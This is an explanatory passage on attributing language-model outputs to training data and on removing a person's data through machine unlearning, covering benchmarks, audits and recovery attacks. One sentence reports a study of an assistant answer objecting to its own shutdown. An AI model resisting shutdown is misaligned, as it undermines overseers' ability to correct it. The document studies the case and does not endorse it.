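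*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) proves, for a simplified class of models, that a projection with too few entries shrinks the scores of truly influential examples so much that they may be indistinguishable from the scores of unrelated examples.

Choe and colleagues designed LoGRA to make projection more efficient. Ordinary projection computes the full gradient and then shortens it. LoGRA shortens a layer's inputs and output gradients separately and then multiplies them, so it never computes the full gradient. For an 8-billion-parameter model and about 4,000 projected entries, this reduces the projection tables from 128 terabytes to about 1 gigabyte. The developer makes one pass over the training data and saves a short gradient for each example, together with a small table of curvature. Each later query requires one new gradient and a search through the saved ones. Choe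 and colleagues present the system as a possible basis for crediting the people who supply data.

TrackStar is a similar system from Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They applied it to an 8-billion-parameter model and all 365 million passages, about 160 billion tokens, of its pretraining corpus. It processes each gradient in five steps:

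1. Compute the gradient of the loss on the passage.
2. Divide each entry by its typical size during training, which the training software already tracks. This keeps a few unusually large entries from dominating.
3. Project the result to 65,536 numbers.
4. Correct for curvature, using a mixture of training gradients and gradients from the kind of query under study. Including the queries reduces the weight of whatever they all share, such as the wording of a question template.
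5. Scale the list to a length of one.

The score is the dot product of the two processed lists. Scaling both lists to unit length stops passages with huge gradients from appearing at the top of every ranking. It should also raise the rank of a memorised post, whose gradient is small. But the scaled score measures alignment, from −1 to 1, and no longer estimates the change in the query's loss. A payment scheme could not use it as a share, because a score of 0.2 doesn't mean that a passage supplied a fifth of the answer.

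At two bytes per number, TrackStar's lists for the invented company's 4 billion sequences would take about 520 terabytes instead of 64 exabytes. Heo and colleagues compress further by using EK-FAC and the training gradients to choose which directions to keep, then storing only the sign of each number and one overall size for each layer. Some of their versions need less than 16 kilobytes per example, or less than 64 terabytes for the same corpus.

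### Searching for similar text

Text search is much simpler. BM25, a standard search formula, ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. OLMoTrace looks only for exact matches. Embedding search uses a separate model to turn each text into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so this method can find paraphrases.

None of these methods examines the model that produced the answer. If two companies' chatbots gave the same answer, a search of the same documents would return the same results for both, even if only one of the models had trained on them. A search can show where a claim or phrase appears, but not whether that source changed the model or merely matches its answer.

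Chang and colleagues found that many passages with high influence on a model's factual answers do not state the fact. Some strengthen the model's general expectations about a type of question, and others make a common name or place more likely. For a prompt asking which country Carleton College is in, for example, an influential passage may not say that the college is in the United States. Grosse and colleagues studied an answer in which an assistant objected to being shut down. The most influential passage they found for their 52-billion-parameter model was a scene from a science-fiction novel in which a computer called Hal faces separation from its crew. The scene shared few words with the answer.

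A text can also contain all the relevant words and have almost no influence. Grosse and colleagues found that training sequences had much influence only when phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion. When the order was reversed, the influence was near zero. BM25, by contrast, ignores word order.

### What each method requires

| Method | Stored in advance | Work for each query | Access needed |
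|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Nothing, or the training gradients | One gradient, then a dot product with each training gradient | Weights and training data, plus checkpoints for TracIn |
| EK-FAC | About three numbers per weight in a square layer | One gradient divided by the curvature, then new training gradients, shared among a batch of queries | Weights and training data |
| TRAK | A short gradient per example for each model | One short gradient per model, then dot products | Training data, and either the means to train several models or saved checkpoints |
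| LoGRA | A short gradient per example and a small curvature table | One short gradient, then a search | Weights and training data |
| TrackStar | 65,536 numbers per example and the correction tables | One processed gradient, then a dot product with every example | Weights, training data and the training software's statistics |
| BM25 or OLMoTrace | A text index | A text search | The training data and the answer |
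| Embedding search | One list of numbers per document | One embedding, then a search | The training data, the answer and a separate embedding model |

Only the company, or an expert with access to its systems, could run any of these methods on the chatbot. Even someone with the weights may lack the training records. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this situation. It proposes measuring how sensitive the finished model is to an example by training it a little further, with and without that example, and subtracting the effect of the extra training. It also shows that existing gradient methods approximate this further training.

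If the company released its weights, the writer could compute gradients for the 40 posts and compare them with the gradient for the chatbot's answer. But the formula works just as well on text the model has never seen. Grosse and colleagues note that the estimated effect of adding an example is the same as that of removing it, with the sign reversed. A high score for a post would therefore be evidence that the model is sensitive to that kind of text, but the writer would still need separate proof that the company had trained on the post.

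## How closely the estimates match retraining

An influence score predicts the effect of changing the training data, so researchers can check it by making the change, retraining, and comparing the result with the prediction. Retraining is expensive, and they have done this almost entirely with small models or with fine-tuning. Their tests also differ in how closely they match the writer's question about 40 posts and one answer.

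### The usual tests

The most direct test is to retrain the model many times, leaving out a different training example each time, and correlate the measured changes in a query's loss with the predicted changes. Researchers usually use a rank correlation, which compares only the order of the changes.

Removing one example often has too small an effect to measure. Most researchers therefore use the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which leaves out much more data at once:

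1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, such as 100 subsets that each contain half of it.
2. Train one or more models on each subset and record their average loss on the query.
3. Predict each result by adding up the influence scores of the examples in the subset.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predictions and the results, and average it over many queries.

Checking the estimates against retraining takes hundreds of training runs, which is impractical for a large model. The tail-patch test avoids retraining. The researcher takes the examples that a method ranks highest for a query, trains the finished model on them for one more step, and measures how much the probability of the query's text rises. Because this measures the effect of further training on the examples rather than the effect of leaving them out of the original training, text that the model had never seen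 could pass the test too.

### Why a good LDS may not help one person

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) show in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* that if the effects of training examples add up, the LDS is roughly the correlation between the predicted and true effects of individual examples. It therefore measures accuracy across the corpus as a whole. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 documents whose effects are similar in size and average zero. A method predicts the effects of 9,960 documents perfectly but gives the writer's 40 posts a score of zero. The correlation is still √0.996, or about 0.998, although the method is useless to the writer.

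Copies cause a different problem. In the earlier example, either the writer's post or the forum's copy could alone raise the probability of a sentence from 0.1 to 0.9. A random half of the data lacks the copy about half the time, and the post makes a difference only then. Its average contribution is therefore 0.4, so a method that gives the post a score of 0.4 will do well on the LDS. But if the company removed only the post, the probability would stay at 0.9.

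A rank correlation also ignores the size of the predictions. Ilyas and Engstrom found that the predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC were not of the right order of magnitude, and had to rescale them to plot them beside the true values. Such errors would matter a great deal if the predictions were used to set royalties.

### How training noise distorts the tests

Two models trained on the same subset can give different results, which lowers the measured correlation even if the predictions are good. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* gives the relationship for an ordinary correlation:

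measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

Here R is the number of models trained on each subset, and λ is the variance from random choices in training divided by the variance from the choice of subset. The paper estimates λ at 3.43 for an image classifier, 0.19 for a text classifier and 0.39 for GPT-2 on a small Wikipedia dataset. With the usual five models per subset, perfect predictions would score only about 0.77 for the image classifier and 0.96 for GPT-2. The paper recommends estimating the noise from as few as two models per subset and correcting for it. This method reproduced the usual five-model score with a half to a fifth as many training runs.

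Noise is a much bigger problem when only one document is removed. If effects add up and are similar in size, choosing a random half of n examples produces about n/4 times as much variance as choosing one example to remove. With 4,000 examples, a λ (the ratio of noise variance to signal variance) of 0.39 would become about 390. Even a perfect method would then have a correlation of only about 0.11 with retraining results averaged over five models per removal. Using the same random choices in the runs being compared can reduce this noise, but the comparison may still require many runs.

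### A test with 2,550 training runs

*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) repeated a leave-one-out test often enough to get a usable answer. Its method builds on LoGRA, which stores a shortened gradient for every training example. Each layer's shortened gradient is a table of numbers, which LoRIF approximates as the product of two thin tables. A 100-by-100 table has 10,000 numbers, but the most compressed version needs only 200. LoRIF also keeps only the strongest directions of curvature. This compression lets a developer shorten the gradients less, which improves the estimates.

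The researchers took 1,024 Wikipedia passages of 512 tokens each and randomly chose 50 of them for removal. For each of 50 random seeds, they trained GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters, once on all the passages and once without each of the 50, for a total of 2,550 runs. Runs with the same seed shared their starting parameters and data order. The researchers averaged the measured effects and the influence scores over the seeds. Across 487 queries, the mean rank correlation between the two was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGRA.

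This correlation is clearly better than chance but is weak evidence about any one document. If the predicted and actual effects follow bell-shaped distributions, a method with this correlation ranks two randomly chosen documents correctly about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The test conditions also favored the estimates. Each passage made up about 0.1% of the training data. The same share of the invented company's corpus would be 4 billion tokens, or 100,000 times as much text as the writer's posts. The figure describes averages over 50 seeds, not a single model.

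Li and colleagues also measured the LDS on a larger training set of 232,585 passages, using five models for each of 100 random halves. The table shows the most accurate version of each method they tested and the time it took to score 487 queries.

| Method | LDS | Storage (GiB) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.394 | 2.1 (curvature only) | 20 hours |
| LoRIF | 0.343 | 511 | 287 seconds |
| LoGRA | 0.312 | 575 | 211 seconds |
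| TrackStar | 0.262 | 575 | 241 seconds |
| Gradient similarity | 0.058 | 575 | 210 seconds |
| Similarity of the model's internal representations | 0.010 | 0.3 | 0.15 seconds |

EK-FAC is slow because it computes the training gradients again for each batch of queries. The two similarity methods barely predict retraining. Heavy compression also weakens the match with retraining, and LoRIF's LDS fell to 0.139 when it had only 4.1 GiB of storage. Training noise probably explains little of the shortfall. If λ were 0.39 here as well, correcting for the noise would raise LoRIF's score only from 0.343 to about 0.36.

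### Scaling up to 70 billion parameters

The same researchers applied LoRIF to two much larger open models. Preparing the stored gradients took 68 to 72 hours on one GPU for OLMo-3-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. For Apertus-70B, which has 70 billion, it took 186 to 200 hours, and computing the gradients required two GPUs. The stored gradients filled 81 to 1,335 GiB, depending on the model and the compression. Scoring a batch of 1,000 queries took 36 seconds to 14 minutes.

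Those runs covered 2.2 million and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, not a pretraining corpus. The researchers cut the OLMo examples off at 1,024 tokens, so the set contained at most 2.3 billion tokens. At the same rate, preparing 4 trillion tokens would take at least 120,000 GPU-hours, or about five days on 1,000 GPUs. It would also take between about 150 terabytes and 1.2 petabytes of storage. A large AI company could afford the computing time and storage.

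Checking the results would be much harder, because the LDS requires hundreds of retrained models. The evidence for the large models comes instead from the tail-patch test, in which LoRIF scored 0.99% on OLMo and 0.39% on Apertus, compared with 0.55% and 0.18% for LoGRA. On GPT-2, methods that did better on this test also had a higher LDS, except for the one based on internal representations. Nobody has shown that this holds for a model with 70 billion parameters. The test may also favour gradient-based methods, because its extra training step follows a gradient.

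### Differentiating through the whole training run

MAGIC, developed by Ilyas and Engstrom, is much more accurate. It gives every training example a weight, which is 1 in ordinary training and 0 if the example is removed. These weights affect the finished model's loss on a query through a long chain of training steps, and MAGIC works backwards along that chain.

MAGIC begins with the gradient of the query's loss at the end of training. At each earlier step, it reloads the model from that point and calculates how slightly increasing the weight of each example in the batch would have changed the final loss. It then passes the gradient back to the previous step. Adding up the results gives the exact rate at which each example's weight affects the query's loss. This method doesn't need to approximate an inverse Hessian or assume that training reached a minimum, but it still uses a straight line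 to predict the effect of changing a weight from 1 to 0.

To test MAGIC, the researchers removed a random 1% of the training data, retrained with the same random seed, and repeated this with other random subsets. For an image classifier, MAGIC's predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.96 with the retrained models' actual losses, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a Google language model fine-tuned on instructions, the correlation was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than chance. The comparison slightly disadvantages the earlier methods because they estimate the average over many seeds.

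The straight-line estimate becomes less accurate as more data is removed. Chen and colleagues ran MAGIC on a similar image classifier and found a correlation of 0.91 with 1% of the data removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. The better match for small removals is encouraging for someone with little data in the training set, although both sets of experiments removed random groups rather than single examples.

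MAGIC also requires the company to replay the original run exactly, and it requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the weights causes only a small change in the rates that MAGIC calculates. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, and finding a smooth variant can take some work. If the company switched to a smooth variant after receiving a complaint, it would be explaining a different model's answer. One workaround is to start the analysis from the model as it stood after a few hundred steps, but MAGIC then can't attribute anything to the data used in those steps.

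MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, and it needs that much for every query. It would be a poor choice for the writer, because a company that can replay its training run exactly could retrain once without the 40 posts, which would take less compute and show their effect on every query. MAGIC is more useful when someone wants to know how every source affected one output, because it calculates all those effects together.

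### Sharing the cost across queries

Chen and colleagues reduced the computation needed for many queries. When MAGIC processes a weighted mixture of queries in one backward pass, it produces the same mixture of their influences. Their method runs a limited number of these passes, each paired with an extra forward calculation, and estimates each query's influences from the results.

They tested this with 500 queries and measured the LDS with 1% of the data removed:

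| Backward passes | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 (one per query) | 0.91 | 0.995 |

A company that handled 500 complaints with 50 backward passes would run 90% fewer passes, but the correlation would fall by more than half. The test used a language model with 92 million parameters and attributed its outputs to only 2,048 fine-tuning examples.

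The figures in the table come from SPELL, a version of the method that weights every query equally. Another version, MAGE, minimises the total error over all queries. With 100 passes on the image task, MAGE recovered about 97% of the total squared influence, but its LDS was only 0.34. Queries with large influences dominate the total, so a method can estimate those well and many others badly. A company that reported only its total error could make its attributions look far more reliable than they would be for a typical complaint.

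### Removing a fact and searching for its source

Finding the text that taught a model something is a different task from predicting a change in loss. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested how well attribution methods do this in *Under the Influence*, published in November. They trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus with sentences that had a particular property removed. They kept only the queries that the first model answered correctly and the second did not. The removed sentences had apparently made the difference, so a good attribution method should rank them highly.

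For facts such as which country a city is the capital of, the researchers removed every sentence that named both the city and the country. They also removed sentences that named only one, unless that name was very common. The models used the GPT-2 design and trained on either 5.6 billion tokens from Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text, or 4.8 billion tokens from Wikipedia. Only 52 facts in Common Corpus and 261 in Wikipedia passed the retraining check.

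For these facts, at most 35% of the ten highest-ranked sentences in Common Corpus named both entities, and at most 26% did in Wikipedia. Even these results required knowing the right answer, because the ranking subtracted each sentence's influence on a wrong one.

The researchers examined the top ten sentences that K-FAC found in Wikipedia. Of these, 66% named only one of the two entities and 19% named both. About 22% were fragments without a full verb, such as a place and a date. The researchers attribute this to scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

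As in the earlier Carleton College example, some of these sentences may have had a real influence without stating the fact. The researchers didn't retrain without the top ten, so the test can't show how many of them mattered. Even so, a writer whose article stated the fact could go uncredited because a dateline ranked higher.

Results for grammar varied widely. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten sentences had the relevant construction. For reflexives such as "himself", the figure was 30%, while BM25, an ordinary word search, found the right construction every time. In most of the comparisons, sentences with the relevant property scored higher on average than the rest.

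The researchers trained with only one seed. They searched a sample of 5 million sentences plus the relevant sentences for each fact. A search of the full corpus would include many more irrelevant sentences and probably be less precise. They warn that mistaken attributions could lead to unfair compensation and unwarranted blame.

### Why relevant documents can score badly

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* that part of the problem is fixable. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model, on invented facts, so they knew which documents the model had learned each fact from. When each fact appeared in only one document, TRAK ranked that document first about 90% of the time and EK-FAC about 70%. With 50 differently worded documents for each fact, correct documents made up less than 10% of TRAK's top 50 and about 45% of EK-FAC's. When the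 researchers added irrelevant documents that imitated the wording of the queries, TRAK's share fell to nearly zero.

They found that the important evidence was usually in a few tokens, and that averaging over the whole document obscured it. The usual loss makes this worse, because confidently predicted tokens have small gradients. Yu and colleagues corrected for this by calculating the scores with a different loss, −log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the model gives the token. In one case, that change alone moved a correct document from 1,499th place out of 1,500 to 12th.

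Using the new loss and averaging over only the ten highest-scoring tokens raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. In a retraining test on a separate set of real facts, removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest with the new loss reduced the model's accuracy by 40%, compared with 8% when TRAK used its usual scores.

The writer's posts are about 1,000 tokens long, so averaging over all the tokens could easily hide the effect of one influential sentence. But these experiments used fine-tuning and single-token answers. The best number of tokens to average also differed between tasks, and a claimant would have no known correct answers for choosing it. Yu and colleagues advise caution in using current methods for copyright or credit. BM25, a keyword search method, did well throughout their benchmark because the invented facts contained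 distinctive words, so text search may be the better way to find the source of an unusual phrase.

### Deleting what the scores select

If attribution scores predict the effect of removing examples, deleting the highest-ranked ones should clearly change the model. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* on four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used EK-FAC to rank fine-tuning examples by their influence on whether a model declines to answer questions that have no known answer. They selected the 2.5% of examples with the strongest predicted effect in either direction, deleted them or doubled their weight, and retrained.

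The effects were weak and inconsistent, and some went in the wrong direction. Choosing examples by influence was not reliably better than choosing them at random. But keeping the prompts of the selected examples and rewriting the responses changed the models' behaviour strongly in the intended direction, and more than rewriting random examples did. The selected examples were related to the behaviour, but their scores did not correctly predict the effect of removing them, which is what matters to someone who wants to withdraw data.

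Li and colleagues had better results when they used LoRIF to choose groups of Wikipedia passages to remove. For each of ten queries, they removed either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked passages from the full training set and retrained GPT-2 with three seeds. The table shows the average change in perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts the query's text.

| Passages removed | Highest-ranked | Lowest-ranked |
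|---|---|---|
| 128 (0.06%) | +0.87 | −0.07 |
| 1% | +2.87 | −0.68 |
| 10% | +7.87 | −2.65 |
| 25% | +13.11 | −4.25 |

Removing data also shortened the training, which may have raised perplexity by itself. But shorter training can't explain why perplexity fell when the lowest-ranked passages were missing, so the ranking contained useful information about large groups. Luo and colleagues studied a broad behaviour in models that were already pretrained. Such a behaviour may be harder to change by deleting data than the prediction of one passage.

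### The error in a single accusation

Suppose an expert with access to the company's systems finds one of the writer's posts among the ten passages scored as most influential on a factual answer. If the scores were as accurate as those in the test by Sindlinger and colleagues, an expert who accused every source in the top ten of supplying the fact would be wrong at least 65% of the time. If the expert instead compared the post with another randomly chosen document, a method as accurate as LoRIF in the leave-one-out test would rank the two in the wrong order about 36% of the time.

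Neither figure is an error rate for the writer's case, because both come from small models and none of these experiments measured how often a method wrongly attributes the output of a model pretrained on trillions of tokens to one small source. Influence scores also lack the limit on false accusations that a canary or a coin flip before publication provides. A high score justifies examining a post more closely but doesn't prove that the post shaped the answer.

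Attribution is more promising for large collections. If the errors in individual scores are independent, averaging over 1,000 articles reduces the error to about 1/32 of a single article's. This helps only if the articles tend to affect the query in the same way. Otherwise, their true effects cancel out along with the errors. A newspaper's archive on one subject is therefore a better candidate than one person's posts on many subjects. Errors that affect all the articles alike, such as extra weight for short texts, don't average out. A company could reasonably use such averages to rank large collections, but the size of the scores is unreliable, so they are a poor basis for exact payments.

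A person is most likely to get a reliable answer when their data was used in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning runs are much shorter than pretraining, so a company that kept its records could repeat one without the person's examples and compare the two models directly.

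## Removing a person's data from a trained model

The hypothetical company used the writer's posts in pretraining, and it won't repeat that run for one complaint. It could instead use machine unlearning, which costs less than retraining and edits the finished model to resemble one trained without the posts. The writer would then need to know how close the resemblance is and whether the company really made the edit.

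### What counts as removal

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) set out the standard definition in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*. The data to be removed is called the forget set. Retraining and unlearning each have a range of possible results, and the definition compares them in the same way as differential privacy. For every set R of possible models, it requires:

Pr(retrained model is in R) ≤ e^ε × Pr(unlearned model is in R) + δ

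The same must hold with the two models swapped. Unlearning is exact when ε and δ are both zero, and approximate otherwise. Suppose 10% of retrained models would complete one of the writer's sentences, and δ is negligible. With an ε of 0.1, the share of unlearned models that complete it must be between about 9% and 11%. With an ε of 2, the share can be anywhere from about 1.4% to 74%.

Under this definition, an unlearned model should still predict a forgotten passage correctly if a model retrained without it would. Triantafillou and colleagues describe how the result of a correct removal depends on how the document affected the model. If the model had memorised a document that affected little else, it loses only that document. If the document also helped the model with other text, the model gets worse at that text too. If the document had almost no effect on anything, the correct edit is to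 leave the model unchanged.

Many of the writer's posts may be of this last kind, so the company could come close to meeting the definition by doing nothing. That might reassure a writer who fears disclosure, but it doesn't address the objection that the company never asked for consent.

### A document, a person or an output

The definition covers only the effect of listed documents. Triantafillou and colleagues call removing that effect "untraining" and would reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour, including what the model learned from examples that nobody listed. In the writer's case, untraining means making the model match one trained without the 40 posts. To remove everything the model knows about the writer, it would have to match one trained without the newspaper profile and the forum threads as well.

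A method can do well at the narrower task and fail at the wider one. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments in which methods designed for untraining failed badly at removing corrupted training data when researchers had found only some of the corrupted examples. A company that had found only half of the pages about the writer would face the same problem.

Even if a company finds and removes every page about a person, its model may still produce information about them. Bogen and colleagues imagine a company that retrains without any data about one person but keeps data about similar people. If a user then includes the person's address and other details in a prompt, the model may correctly infer the person's state of health. It could also produce a deleted phone number, because it has learned what phone numbers look like.

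An output filter blocks answers without changing the model. Bogen and colleagues point out that a filter must detect what it blocks, so the system as a whole still holds information about it. They add that most methods sold as unlearning for generative AI also just make certain outputs less likely, even those that change the model's parameters.

### The main approximate methods

Gradient ascent is ordinary training in reverse. The developer calculates the gradient of the loss on the forget set, which is the data to be forgotten, and moves the parameters to raise the loss. This requires only the model and the forget set. In the earlier four-token example, each step lowers the score of "all" and raises the other three. The loss has no upper limit, so the process has no natural stopping point. The push on the score of "all" is one minus its probability, so it grows from 0.56 towards 1 as the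 token becomes less likely. Because the model uses the same parameters for all other text, the process soon damages its performance there too. A common fix, gradient difference, adds ordinary training on a retain set, which is data whose effects should stay.

Preference methods come from the techniques that teach chatbots to favour one answer over another. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the text to be forgotten as a rejected answer. Its steps point the same way as gradient ascent, but it multiplies each one by a weight:

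weight = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

Here r is the text's current probability divided by its probability under the original model, and β is a setting. With β = 1, the weight starts at 1 and drops to 0.18 when the probability is a tenth of its original value, and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth. Training therefore pushes the probability down less strongly as it falls. The developer has to keep the original model for comparison and usually adds a retain set.

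Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains one layer of the network to replace its usual activations with a fixed random pattern on text from the forget set. On retained text, it trains the layer to behave as before.

Attribution can guide removal in two ways. The influence function already estimates how far the parameters would move if an example were absent, so a developer can simply apply that move. *GUARD*, by Niu, Ma and colleagues (2025), instead uses a simple attribution score to decide how strongly to forget each example:

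score = average gradient on the retain set · gradient on the example

A high score means that pushing the model away from the example will also push it away from the retained data. GUARD gives such examples less weight:

weight = n × e^(−score/τ) / (sum of e^(−score/τ) over the forget set)

The forget set has n examples, and τ controls how much the weights differ. Niu and colleagues used τ = 0.03. With that value, two posts with scores of 0 and 0.03 would get weights of 1.46 and 0.54. The developer calculates the weights once and then uses them in gradient ascent, NPO or a similar method.

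GUARD's score is the plain gradient similarity that barely predicted retraining in the LoRIF test. GUARD uses it for an easier task, showing where forgetting will do harm. But to protect the model, GUARD forgets examples less when they closely resemble the rest of the data. If the writer's cooking posts resemble thousands of other recipes, GUARD will forget them less than the writer's more unusual posts.

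### What the methods forget and what they damage

TOFU, a widely used benchmark, has 4,000 question-answer pairs covering 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the pairs, then use an unlearning method to remove some. Niu and colleagues removed 10% of them from LLaMA-2-7B, a Meta model from 2023. The table shows, in per cent, how much the model's answers overlapped with the original ones and the probability it gave to the original answers.

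| Method | Overlap, retained | Probability, retained | Overlap, forgotten | Probability, forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 98.6 | 99.0 | 98.5 | 99.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Gradient ascent with GUARD | 22.4 | 17.5 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Gradient difference | 47.2 | 55.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Training to answer "I don't know" | 78.2 | 93.9 | 5.3 | 85.2 |
| NPO | 78.5 | 92.3 | 35.2 | 38.5 |
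| NPO with GUARD | 89.3 | 97.2 | 33.8 | 38.2 |
| RMU | 84.5 | 95.2 | 33.5 | 37.8 |

Gradient ascent destroyed the model's knowledge of all 200 authors, including the 180 it was supposed to keep. Its answers about the authors it was meant to forget shared almost no words with the correct answers. This is also a bad sign, because a model never trained on those authors would still write fluent guesses that matched some words by chance.

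Training the model to say "I don't know" had the opposite problem. The model almost never gave the original answers, but it still assigned them a probability of 85%, so anyone who could read the probabilities would find the information nearly intact.

Niu and colleagues measure the trade-off as the performance lost on retained data for every 100 points of forgetting. Measured by overlap, NPO lost 31.7 points and NPO with GUARD lost 14.3. When GUARD used only a fifth of the retained data, the loss was still only 17.8 points, which is useful because a company can't compute gradients on trillions of tokens for each request. The paper's proof that GUARD improves this trade-off over gradient ascent covers a single step and needs a condition that held in only 28% of the checks on TOFU, though GUARD still did better in the experiments.

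The table doesn't include scores for a model retrained without the forgotten authors. MUSE, another benchmark, provides a model retrained without the text to be forgotten. Its two collections are BBC news articles, with 0.8 million tokens to forget and 1.6 million to keep, and the Harry Potter books. It tests whether the edited model can recite the forgotten text, whether it can answer questions about it, and whether a membership test can still detect that the model was trained on it. A membership score between −5% and 5% counts as success. A score can fall outside that range in either direction, because a suspiciously low probability for the text also reveals that someone removed it.

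On the news articles, NPO with GUARD kept more knowledge than RMU (50.0 versus 43.1). Niu and colleagues report that GUARD's membership score on MUSE was 13.7 points worse than the best existing method's. They call this gap tolerable, but the range that counts as success is only 10 points wide.

Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, tested eleven methods on TOFU, checking whether each one forgot the data, kept everything else, avoided revealing the deletion to outsiders, and left evidence that the provider could show the user. No method passed all four tests. Seven forgot well, but only one of the eleven met their standard for keeping the rest of the model's knowledge, and that one revealed which data had been deleted. They describe NPO's damage to retained knowledge as a collapse, whereas Niu and colleagues found it fairly mild, so the result evidently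 depends heavily on the settings and measures used.

### An audit of the definition itself

Benchmark scores don't measure ε. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) estimate a lower limit for it. They set aside a pool of data, train a model on a random half of the pool and the rest of the training set, and then use the unlearning method to remove that half. An auditor looks at the result and guesses which half it was. If the removal worked, the auditor can do no better than chance. The more often the auditor guesses correctly over repeated runs, the larger ε must be.

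For an image classifier, the pool contained 4,500 pictures. ε was at least 79.5 for gradient ascent followed by further training on the retained data, and at least 81.5 for further training alone. Values this large place no useful limit on the model. Yet both models' accuracy on the pictures they were meant to forget had fallen to 59%, close to the 53–54% they scored on new ones, so someone who checked only accuracy would have concluded that the models had forgotten nearly everything.

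The worst result, an ε of at least 142.5, came from a method that applies an influence-style correction using the Hessian. Its formal guarantee covers only models whose loss curves upwards everywhere, which excludes neural networks. Two methods that add random noise, and whose guarantees do cover the networks tested, passed the audit. Passing is weak evidence, though. One of them showed an ε of about zero even at settings where its guarantee allowed 100,000, so the audit probably misses a lot.

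A second experiment is closer to the writer's case because removing a character's text resembles removing a person's. Sarmasarkar and colleagues trained a small text model on 300 roles from Shakespeare and removed 33 of them. The lower limit on ε was 16.06 for further training, 4.18 for the Hessian method and only 0.17 for gradient ascent. A method can therefore perform very poorly on one task and pass on another. These figures describe the removal of many examples together, from models far smaller than a chatbot. Each audit also required 50 training runs to calibrate the guesses and at least ten more to test them.

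### Recovering what the model forgot

A method can make one wording unlikely without removing its content. Triantafillou and colleagues describe experiments from 2025 in which models edited with gradient ascent or NPO stopped producing the target text but still produced paraphrases with the same information. When an edit lowers one token's probability, the probability of other tokens must rise. In the four-token example, if the probability of "all" drops to zero and the other tokens keep their relative probabilities, "the" rises from 0.33 to 0.59. If "the" begins a paraphrase, the edit has made that paraphrase more likely.

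Light further training can bring back more. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger took models that had supposedly unlearned a set of facts, fine-tuned them on some of those facts, and tested them on others that couldn't be guessed from the first group. For facts learned in pretraining, this recovered 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning, so the information must still have been in the parameters. If the company later fine-tuned its edited chatbot on a few of the forum's copies, the other posts might come back too.

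Storing the model at lower precision can also undo an edit, because unlearning usually changes each parameter only slightly. The TOFU test of GUARD used about 60 updates with a step size of 0.00001. Its optimiser moves a parameter by roughly that amount each time, so a parameter would shift by about 0.0006 at most. To save memory, companies often round parameters to one of 16 values (4-bit precision). If a group of parameters runs from −0.06 to 0.06, those values are 0.008 apart, and a parameter that shifted by 0.0006 would still round to the same value as before in about 12 cases out of 13.

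In 2024, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested unlearning methods that also try to keep the model useful. At full precision, the edited models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. After their weights were rounded to 4 bits, they retained 83%. Larger weight changes during unlearning can survive the rounding, but they do more damage to the model's other knowledge and abilities.

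A fair recovery test gives the edited model and the retrained model the same training on the writer's posts. Any model will learn the posts with enough training, so the edited model has retained information from them only if it learns them faster than the retrained model, which was never trained on them before the test.

### Request after request

A company would receive removal requests continually. Bogen and colleagues note that many thousands of people might ask, and suggest that a company could collect the requests and retrain periodically. An approximate method edits a model that it has already edited, so both the damage and the errors can build up. If each request reduced the model's remaining performance by 1%, about 37% of the original performance would be left after 100 requests. The 2024 paper that introduced the MUSE benchmark reported that the methods it tested could not handle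 successive requests or large removals.

Formal guarantees also weaken with each removal, because the values of ε add up. Twenty removals at 0.1 each give a total of 2, which allowed anything from 1.4% to 74% in the earlier example. Most methods then train on retained data to repair the damage from removal, so a later repair may restore what an earlier request removed, for instance if the retained data includes a page that quotes the person who made that request.

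### Why the finished model can't prove deletion

The discussion so far has assumed that the company is honest. *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, a 2025 survey of verification methods, considers a dishonest company, which controls the whole training process and can alter the data, the updates and the records, or fine-tune the finished model to pass whatever test the auditor uses.

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that inspecting a model's final parameters cannot show whether a person's data has been removed, because training on different data can lead to the same parameters. They compare a model to a Lego castle built with bricks borrowed from friends. If two friends lent identical bricks and one wants a brick back, the builder can return the spare and leave the castle as it is, since nobody can tell from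 the castle whose brick is in it.

The argument also applies to training records. Suppose the company logs the model's parameters at every step and the batch of examples it used to reach the next one. An auditor can repeat any step and check that the result matches. But each step depends on the average gradient of its batch, and different batches can have almost the same average. The company can therefore replace each logged batch that contained the person's data with another batch that gives nearly the same step. The log then describes a model trained without the data, even though the model hasn't changed.

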